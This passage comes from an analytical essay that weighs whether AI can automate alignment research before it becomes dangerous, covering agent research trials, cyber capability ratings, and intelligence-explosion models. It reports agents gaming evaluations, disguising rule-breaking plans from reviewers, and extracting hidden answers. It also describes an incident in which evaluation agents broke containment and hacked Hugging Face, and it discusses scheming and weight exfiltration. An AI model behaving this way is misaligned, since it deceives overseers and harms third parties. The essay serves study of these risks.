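Some agents cheated here too. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it had tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the flagged attempts were included in the reported results. The researchers noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

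Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that has no such score. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents based on Opus 4.8, one question per agent, and asked the papers' authors to review the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect when a model receives data unlike the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and an additional budget for computing power.

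The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and much like their own. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers outright, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

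The agents lacked judgement. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. The agent working on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The team found no sign that the agents had faked results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments did not support them.

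Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team disclosed that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But it could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and OpenAI has since released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

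Soares and Karnofsky could both find support in these results. The agents failed in the kind of situation Soares described, where a researcher has no instructions for what to do next and has to go back to the overall aim. An agent that keeps adding caveats to a failing paper is ambling around in much the sense he meant. Karnofsky could answer that the agents were not good enough yet, and that their failure does not show whether better ones would be dangerous. Neither of the developments Karnofsky thought should change minds had clearly happened.

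OpenAI's own figures fit the same pattern. It gives its "automated research intern" some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the six months before the September announcement, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI used another AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

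OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, it would run experiments with less human supervision, and it would need the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. OpenAI expects such a system to be able to work on alignment too.

### How dangerous AI had become by late 2026

The clearest measurement of a dangerous ability concerns hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which abilities require extra safeguards, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general aim. GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models had reached only the High level below it.

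On 1 September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, the company released Astra broadly, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. It also limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. So OpenAI thinks people can use a model past one of the company's danger levels if the safeguards are strong enough. A supporter of the order premise would have to show that such safeguards will fail.

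The rating covers one of several skills. Astra could use that skill in one of the escapes Leike worried about, where a model breaks through security to copy its own weights. The rating does not measure whether Astra would lie to its developers, win over an engineer or survive for long outside OpenAI's computers.

By then, less capable models had already done damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated about 1,200 agents and reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI said Astra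 was not involved.

The incident is weak evidence of scheming, since the agents do not seem to have been after power, but it is much stronger evidence that containment can fail. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then paused some of its training. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and Astra's hacking ability had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

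In Anthropic's studies, Wen and colleagues caught agents extracting hidden answers to raise their score, and Chen and colleagues caught agents trying to get a rule-breaking plan past a reviewer. Judging by METR's account, the July agents also seem to have been preoccupied with how they would be scored, but they had the skill to break into another company. An automated researcher can do harm without a secret plan to take over, because an ordinary habit of chasing the score becomes dangerous once the AI is capable enough.

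### Which threshold came first

AI seems to have acquired at least one very dangerous skill, hacking, before it could do most of an alignment researcher's job, which looks bad for the plan. OpenAI rated a model Critical for hacking in the same summer that agents using slightly older models failed at open-ended research. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Kirgis and colleagues did not test Astra, and a model that can plan a long attack may also be better at planning research.

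That is still far from the full danger threshold. To take power from people, an AI would need to be able to hack, deceive them for a long time, acquire resources and survive attempts to shut it down. The July attack came to light within days. Leike suggested in 2023 measuring all of these abilities in one model and comparing them with its usefulness as an alignment researcher, but no published study has done so. The evidence on usefulness and danger comes from different models, teams and tasks.

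How much this matters depends on the version of the plan. If AI is only an assistant, the order premise already looks false, because agents have found methods that reduce measurable alignment failures, people could check their work, and no disaster resulted. For an automated researcher that does nearly everything, it is still unclear whether the premise holds. The abilities the 2026 agents lacked, such as choosing a research direction and knowing when to abandon one, are close to those Filan and Soares associated with danger. By the time a model has them, it will very probably be able to hack at the Critical level or beyond. Developers who want such a researcher should therefore expect it to be capable of serious harm if it tried, and expect to rely on Carlsmith's three options to get honest work from it.

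## How fast AI could move past the human level

The speed premise is that AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it quickly, perhaps in months or less, unless somebody intervenes. The main argument for it is that AI will take over AI research and speed it up. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They expect AI to do much more, and perhaps all, of AI research within a few years, and think an explosion could follow, though they call the evidence preliminary. People other than the plan's critics also take this possibility seriously. Chan's co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton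 and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

### The feedback loop

A company can improve its AI by adding more and better chips or by improving its software, which here includes training data, algorithms, code and how the company organises research. Better chips usually take years to make, but better software can be used almost immediately, and if that software is an AI that does research, it helps find the next improvement. Most arguments for a very fast takeoff therefore consider only software improvements and assume that the number of chips stays roughly constant.

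As AI gets better at research, it adds to an AI company's research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. Chan and colleagues estimated that this workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. They based this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day and on a test of AI research skills in which models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than the models of 2026, and that all the computing power goes to research, with none left for customers.

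A feedback loop does not have to end in an explosion. Better computer chips have run better chip-design tools for decades without causing one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could reach a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep getting faster even if the company added no people, chips or other outside resources. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last, and the extra AI researchers may not make up for it.

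### A worked example

Suppose a company doubles the quality of its AI software in 4 months, so it can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. Suppose also that each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. The table shows how long 5, 10 and 20 doublings take.

| Multiple | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
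|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.3 | 36 months | 14 years | 210 years |

If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first five take 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0 months, and the total would never reach 13.4 months, however many more followed. If each takes 1.3 times as long, the first five take 4, 5.2, 6.8, 8.8 and 11.4 months, and progress slows.

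The dispute about speed is largely about this multiple. It is hard to settle by watching AI progress, because the cases look similar at first. The second doubling would finish after about 7 months if the multiple were 0.7, compared with about 9 months if it were 1.3.

Chan and colleagues calculate the multiple from a standard economic model of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research effort. λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles E, because the company can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. This multiple is below 1 if λ is larger than β, meaning that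 extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Economists often use the ratio λ/β, which they call r, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues took λ and β from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them from the history of three subfields of AI research. The averages were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give a multiple of 0.76. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months.

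The value of λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually put λ at 1 or less because they assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If the ratio r is right but λ is only 1, the multiple rises to about 0.82, which would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

### What a doubling means

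Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent models of this kind mostly measure how cheaply a company can run AI of a given ability. A doubling of software quality is therefore not a doubling of intelligence. The models describe a "labour explosion", in which the company gets more and more researchers who are no smarter than before. He thinks this makes the models something of a lower bound, because the company could also use its researchers to make AI more intelligent, and would presumably do both.

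An intelligence explosion that only added copies of a human-level researcher would not shorten the human-level period. It would provide far more labour during that period, which is what the plan to automate alignment research needs. The premise that this period will be short therefore requires AI systems to become more capable as well as more numerous.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates that a million-fold improvement in software might give a company 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. If the company started with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, it would end with 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would be ahead of the best human expert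 by about three times as much as that expert is ahead of the median expert.

A million-fold improvement is about 20 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, all 20 would take about 19 months. The first five would take 14 months, and the last ten would take about five weeks. If ability rises roughly in step with the number of doublings, AI would still be fairly close to where it started after more than a year, and would then leave the human range very quickly. The plan would therefore have most of its time at the beginning.

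### What could slow the loop

All of these figures assume that the returns to research effort stay high, and the evidence for that is weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. But their 90% ranges are about 0.7 to 2.1 in one subfield, 0.4 to 2.7 in another and 1.1 to 3.2 in the third, so the data for the first two are compatible with a loop that fades. Companies were also adding computing power very quickly during the years the estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added chips, in which case r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and a more capable AI might achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

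So far, AI agents seem to take the easy gains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by collecting the low-hanging ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each further 1% of speed takes a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and the models made only small contributions.

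Computing power for experiments could be a tighter limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company had a million automated researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher could run very few experiments.

Whether a fixed number of chips would stop the loop depends on how large the experiments must be. If researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model, they can make a lot of progress without more chips. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Chan and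 colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

Some algorithms also help only when there is enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. This could mean that progress will stall if companies stop adding chips, or only that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large models because their employers kept building larger ones.

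A third limit is the work that AI can't yet do. As in Leike's calculation about alignment research, a company whose staff still have to do 1% of the work can go at most about 100 times faster. Progress can stall much sooner if AI helps with only one part of the process. Suppose that two necessary steps in training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's computing power to zero, the total falls by only half, so efficiency doubles once and then stays there until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think that such spurts are likely in AI research.

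They also think that AI could improve much faster in some skills than in others. Companies can train models quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms. Biology depends more on slow and costly experiments. AI might therefore become superhuman at making AI cheaper while improving only slowly at much else. Alignment research could be among the slower fields, because it includes many of the "hard fuzzy tasks" on which Leike's team had made little progress. If so, AI could speed up capabilities research before it could do most alignment research, and capabilities research might already be moving very fast when the human-level period starts.

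### Forecasts of the passage

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled what happens after AI fully automates AI research. The results depend on four quantities: how much automation speeds up software progress at the start, the value of r, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much researchers get in each other's way when very many of them work at once. Forethought, the research organisation that published the model, put the chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten at about 20%. A "year of progress" here means a year at recent rates, when both chips and software were improving, although the gains in the model come from software alone.

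Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the specific numbers. The limits of software are the most speculative part, because they come largely from interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than a human brain an AI could become. In a LessWrong discussion, one of them agreed that the uncertainty about these limits was much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make a very dramatic intelligence explosion more likely.

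Even accurate numbers would not be enough to predict how long the human-level period lasts. That also depends on how many years of ordinary progress separate an automated researcher from a superintelligence, which nobody has measured. In Davidson and Houlden's model, AI would more likely than not cross that gap in less than a year if it is three years of ordinary progress, but would be unlikely to do so if it is ten.

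*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had AI pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence less than a year later, in early 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, said that most of the team expected slower progress and suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

The group has changed its forecast dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier. A November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These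 revisions concern when an explosion would start. One that starts later could be just as fast, so they are weak evidence about whether the human-level period will be long enough for the plan.

Other forecasters have been more cautious about timing. In an August 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, a measure that combines chips and better algorithms, would become three times faster by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. These forecasts do not contradict Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which applies only once AI has fully automated the research. Clark, who helps to lead Anthropic's work on the subject, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

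### How much AI had sped up research by late 2026

By 2026, AI was doing much more of the work at AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until about 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces, and later had agents write and edit whole files. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues.

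OpenAI's researchers were also using far more AI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. Spending rose fastest from late July, when he guesses that staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence so far measures how much companies use AI, and a company can use a lot of AI without learning much faster. A better test is how much more research gets done. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large that gain would have to be for an acceleration to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's scale for comparing models. The calculation has three steps.

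1. On past trends, making AI algorithms twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. So to keep progress steady, research effort must double every time efficiency doubles.
3. If the loop is to run without outside help, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort by themselves. That requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

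They then compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic's engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

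Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which strengthens that conclusion, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

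Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, described the calculation in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) as "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

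METR measures AI's abilities by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length doubled about every 7 months until 2024 and has doubled about every 3 months since. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take a person several months. That date is close to OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher. The speedup is only weak evidence for the feedback loop, because it began in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

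The 2026 measurements therefore leave the main question about the speed premise open. They show companies automating research quickly, the condition under which the loop might take off, but they were taken while people still did much of the work and companies were still adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues think only the companies have the data needed to narrow the range, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers.

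### Whether training runs leave enough time

In 2023, Leike called a fast takeoff reasonably likely. He told Filan that a model good enough for alignment research could presumably also find ways to use computing power more efficiently, and that its developers could use those to train a much more capable model shortly afterwards. He found this story appealing on the surface but thought practice would be more complicated. Large pre-training runs, in which a new model first learns from a vast amount of text, usually take a few months, he said, and "in the meantime, you still get to use the system". He also considered it an open question how many easy efficiency gains were left.

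Large training runs could still take three months or more in 2026, so this reply still applies to any improvement that requires a new one. In the worked example with a multiple of 0.76, the first three doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. If every doubling needed a three-month run, training time would start to slow progress at the third doubling, and the last ten could not fit into five weeks.

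Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time", and compares it to the time sound takes to travel from a speaker back to its microphone before it can get any louder. His mathematics shows that if the generation time never falls below some minimum, AI's abilities cannot rise to infinity by a fixed date, though they do in the simplest models. They can still grow faster than exponentially. For example, if each new model takes three months, and the first improves software quality 2-fold, the next 4-fold and the next 16-fold, the total gain after nine months is 128-fold.

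A long training run limits how often the model changes more than how much it changes. This is a problem for bootstrapping, which needs each generation to be only slightly more capable than the one that aligned it. If a training run takes three months, developers would have that long to work on the next model, but that model might be far more capable than the current one. Ord similarly argues that society loses the chance to learn from moderately powerful AI when each release is a large jump.

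Developers can also improve a model without a new pre-training run, and Leike's reply is much weaker in that case. They can keep training the same model, for instance with reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This works especially well for AI research, because an agent can change some code, run it and quickly see whether the change helped. Developers can also improve the software around the model, such as the tools it uses, and make training more efficient, so that reaching the same ability takes less time.

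Leike's examples of a fast takeoff fit this route better than his reply does. The systems for Go, Dota and StarCraft that he mentioned learned largely by reinforcement learning, and they improved from week to week during training. A company that improved its automated researcher in the same way would replace it with a more capable one every week or so. The steps would be smaller, which helps bootstrapping, but the company would have much less time to check each one.

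It is not known how far a company can get without a new pre-training run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training runs and other slow processes hold back progress, and they want governments to consider requiring companies to report such evidence. Without it, developers can't count on training runs to give them a few months with each system.

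## How much alignment research fits into a short period

The workload premise is that the alignment research needed during the human-level period would take longer than the period lasts, even with automated researchers doing most of it. The amount of research AI can do depends on how many months the period lasts, how many copies a company can run, how fast each copy works, and how often the copies have to wait for people, chips or earlier results. Leike was counting on the number and speed of copies when he hoped for the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week.

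### An optimistic estimate

A commenter on MIRI's 2025 essay made a more detailed estimate. It starts when a company hands its research over to AIs that are slightly better than top human experts at AI research, alignment research, philosophy and most other work on a computer. The commenter guessed that these AIs would do about 3 million years of human work per year and each run at about 50 times human speed, though both numbers are very uncertain. The estimate assumes that the company spends 20% of its resources on alignment and 80% on making AI more capable.

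1. At 50 times human speed, 3 million years of work per year takes 60,000 AIs.
2. A fifth of them, 12,000, work on alignment.
3. In two months each of these does about 8 years of work, and in six months it does 25.

Two months would therefore produce about 100,000 years of alignment research, or more than 11,000 a week, which agrees with Leike's figure. The commenter expected the true amount to be higher because the AIs would keep improving. Once they were five times as productive, another two months would produce about 42 years of work from each. Chan and colleagues' estimate of a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers is about seven times as large to begin with.

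The estimate assumes that the AIs are already almost perfectly aligned, meaning that they try hard to do the right thing even on open-ended work that nobody can easily check. The other person in the exchange objected that this assumes the hard part is already solved, since methods that work on current models may not work on an AI that can do research by itself. The commenter agreed that this was their main disagreement, and put the chance that AIs at this level would scheme by default at about 40%. But the commenter thought that if the work was successfully handed off to aligned AIs, things would probably go well unless takeoff was very fast, alignment was very difficult or alignment research needed a lot of computing power.

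The critic also saw no reason to think that the remaining alignment work was much smaller than the capabilities work needed to reach superintelligence. Nobody has a good estimate of either amount. So the arithmetic can show how much research might fit into a short period, but not whether that would be enough.

### The work left to people

The estimate also assumes that the AIs never have to wait for a person. The share of the work that AI can't do limits the whole project, however many copies the company runs, as Leike's own calculation about the last 1% of tasks implies. The table shows how many years the same human staff would need without AI to make as much progress as they would in two months with it.

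| Share of the work AI does | Two months are worth, if AI's share takes no time | Two months are worth, if AI works at 50 times human speed and can't divide its share among copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 99% | 17 years | 5.6 years |
| 99.9% | 167 years | 7.9 years |

The middle column is an upper limit because it is calculated as if the AI's share of the work took no time. The last column applies to a research project in which each step depends on the one before, so running extra copies of the AI doesn't help.

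The same limit determines how many people a company would need. The 12,000 AIs in the estimate do as much work as 600,000 people. If humans still had to do 10% of the work, the company would need about 67,000 people to keep up with the AIs. At 1% it would need about 6,000, and at 0.1% about 600. A company with fewer researchers than that would have AIs waiting for instructions or doing research that nobody was directing.

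MIRI suggested that alignment could take several generations of researchers. If that means 90 years at the field's present size, the work would take nine years with 90% automation, eleven months with 99%, and about five weeks with 99.9%. So whether AI does most of the research or nearly all of it could matter more than whether the human-level period lasts two months or six.

Two commenters disagreed about how near such automation is under *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. One thought that AIs able to complete week-long machine learning tasks could speed up safety work 5 to 10 times, even without having any interesting ideas, if they were cheap and fast enough. The other replied that this would require automating more than 90% of the work, and that people often have to understand the details of an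 experiment to learn anything from it and lose time explaining what they want and correcting the AI's mistakes. They disagreed about speed largely because they disagreed about what alignment research is. The second commenter thought that aligning AI ultimately requires a person to reach a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and doubted that week-long tasks make up 90% of the path to it. The first thought that ordinary machine learning research could improve the odds without such understanding.

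### Experiments and work in sequence

Research also has to wait for experiments. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, which is an advantage when thousands of AIs share the same chips. But he adds that if ordinary pre-training turned out to produce scheming models, researchers would have to try many different kinds of pre-training, and the computing power needed would rise quickly.

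Experiments take time as well as chips. If training a test model takes a day, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person spends the equivalent of 50 days waiting for the result. In two months, AIs could run only about 60 such experiments in a row. More chips would let them run more experiments at once, but would not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Research that consists mainly of thinking does not have this problem, and the commenter under MIRI's essay expected that AIs could do it for a very long time.

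Thinking can also be hard to divide. In the comments under an earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer sketched a chain of AIs that imitate Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI that could do three months of Yudkowsky's work would build one that could do six months of it, and so on up to decades. For the first step, many copies of the three-month AI might together produce what the six-month AI would.

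Another commenter replied that this does not work in general. Many computations can't run much faster in parallel without an impractically large number of processors, and people who work one after another lose a lot at each handoff. The commenter added that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this experiment years earlier and that it had failed. Clymer accepted that his scheme was probably far from the best and said he had chosen it because it was simple to discuss.

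This objection is stronger against plans that rely on many AIs than against plans that rely on fast ones. A single AI that runs at 50 times human speed and can keep its own work in mind for years does about eight years of connected thinking in two months. If the AIs of the human-level period can work on their own for only a week or a month at a time, their labour is worth much less than the total number of years implies.

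### Why alignment research may be harder to automate

The period also has to be long enough for alignment research to keep up with capabilities research, so it matters which of the two is easier for AI to automate. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge the results.

- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score has improved. Much capabilities research is like this, since a developer can measure how well a model predicts text or solves coding problems. Some alignment research is too, such as work to make models less sycophantic.
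- In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a theory fits the data and whether the mathematics is right. The questions are vaguer, but new experiments and formal proofs keep correcting the answers.
- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where experts often disagree for a very long time.

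He classes a lot of alignment research as normal science. Researchers can change a model, examine its internals and rerun an experiment at computer speed, which biologists and neuroscientists can't do with their subjects. He therefore expects AI could automate this part about as well as it automates physics or biology. Conceptual alignment research worries him more. It includes finding new ways AI could go wrong, judging methods that no one can test yet, and combining the evidence into a case that a system is safe.

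Carlsmith calls research conceptual if nobody can test it by the time they have to rely on it. Einstein's theory of relativity required deep conceptual thinking, but Carlsmith does not count it because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. Some conceptual questions therefore become ordinary science later. For instance, people could only argue about whether an AI would deceive its developers until there were models capable enough to test. In a short takeoff, developers might need answers about superintelligence before they could test them.

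Carlsmith's hope is that automated researchers could start with the work that people can check and use it to make the rest easier to check. They could, for example, run a huge number of experiments on scalable oversight:

- Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, working with that AI, arrive at the same results.
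- They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI help.
- They could simulate a small civilisation, ask AIs to predict what will happen to it, and run the simulation to find out.

They could also study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones that people can still check, and use this to predict its behaviour on tasks that people can't check. Carlsmith thinks such work could be enough to build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, though he is only cautiously optimistic. He assumes that aligning a superintelligence would need many more such advances.

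This is the best answer to the worry that alignment research is too vague to automate. But the empirical research has to improve the ways of judging conceptual research before people can trust much of it, and both kinds of research have to fit into the period before a more capable system arrives. Carlsmith also admits that these experiments are hardest to run in philosophy and similar fields, which have few agreed answers to test against.

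Capabilities researchers face some of the same difficulties. Their models also cheat on tests and flatter the people who grade them, and companies have a strong commercial reason to fix this. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring because the solutions might carry over to alignment. He also points out that companies may automate capabilities research first and reach the vaguer sciences late, with little time left. Mistakes also do less harm in capabilities research, where a failed training run means starting again, while a flaw in the evidence that a system is safe might leave no chance to try again.

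A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought the difference could be permanent. Developers can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by objective measures such as revenue or, later, chip and electricity production, but they can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong. If this makes capabilities research inherently easier to automate, no amount of effort on automating alignment research will change that.

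### Whether anyone can judge the results

People can judge research either by testing what it produces or by following its reasoning. Leike originally argued that judging alignment research is easier than doing it. *Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024) examines what happens when people rely on tests alone. In its scenario, an AI invents new alignment methods, trains models with them and runs experiments designed by people, who then look at the results.

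They argue that this saves less human work than it seems to. People can trust the results only if they have good reason to believe that the whole setup, including the AI researcher, its working environment and the tests, would catch an unsafe model. Writing down that reason amounts to designing an alignment method by hand, and the method needs as much scrutiny as any other human-written one. For example, people would have to show that models could not exploit human judges' consistent mistakes.

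Alternatively, people could check the AI's reasoning as well as its test results, but they would then have to understand new algorithms, new kinds of experiment and arguments for why subtle failures will not happen. Irving, Korbak and Hilton do not think either approach is hopeless, and they accept that automation might still make progress much faster. But people would still have to do some of the most important work, some of it before the automated researchers start. They also suggest looking for less automated versions of each method that weaker models could carry out earlier, which would leave more time to improve the method.

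Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in the comments under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*. He argued that training an AI on human judgement teaches it to produce work that people approve of, so if people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can't train an AI to do good research. He imagined that in 2020 Open Philanthropy wanted an AI to tell it that its own forecast of AGI in 2050 was groundless. If its judges always rewarded whoever reassured them, training on their choices would never produce such an AI.

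Clymer answered that developers could reward how an AI investigates a question instead of what it concludes. Graders would ask whether it changed its mind when the evidence changed and whether it noticed the important uncertainties. They would use questions they had no strong opinion about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers could then test the AI by leaving everything written after 2020 out of its training and seeing whether it made superhuman forecasts or rediscovered later findings. If it did, they would have some reason to believe it on questions that nobody could check.

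Clymer's tests could show that an AI can reason better than its graders, but they are much weaker evidence that it will be honest when it knows no answer exists to check it against. Clymer concedes that his proposal fails if the AI is seriously misaligned from the start, for example if it secretly aims to please its judges. He also finds it plausible that AIs would be very sycophantic by default. A commenter added that the critics mainly fear research that is subtly wrong but looks like good work. Clymer thought AIs trained to improve their own work would find as many of these errors as people do, but that still leaves the errors people miss.

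Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that these errors could remain even if no AI is scheming. They expect developers to use each generation of AI to estimate how likely the next one is to scheme, and they warn that these estimates could look convincing but be badly wrong. Nobody can safely test whether a very capable AI is aligned by putting it in charge of something important, so researchers have to judge from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

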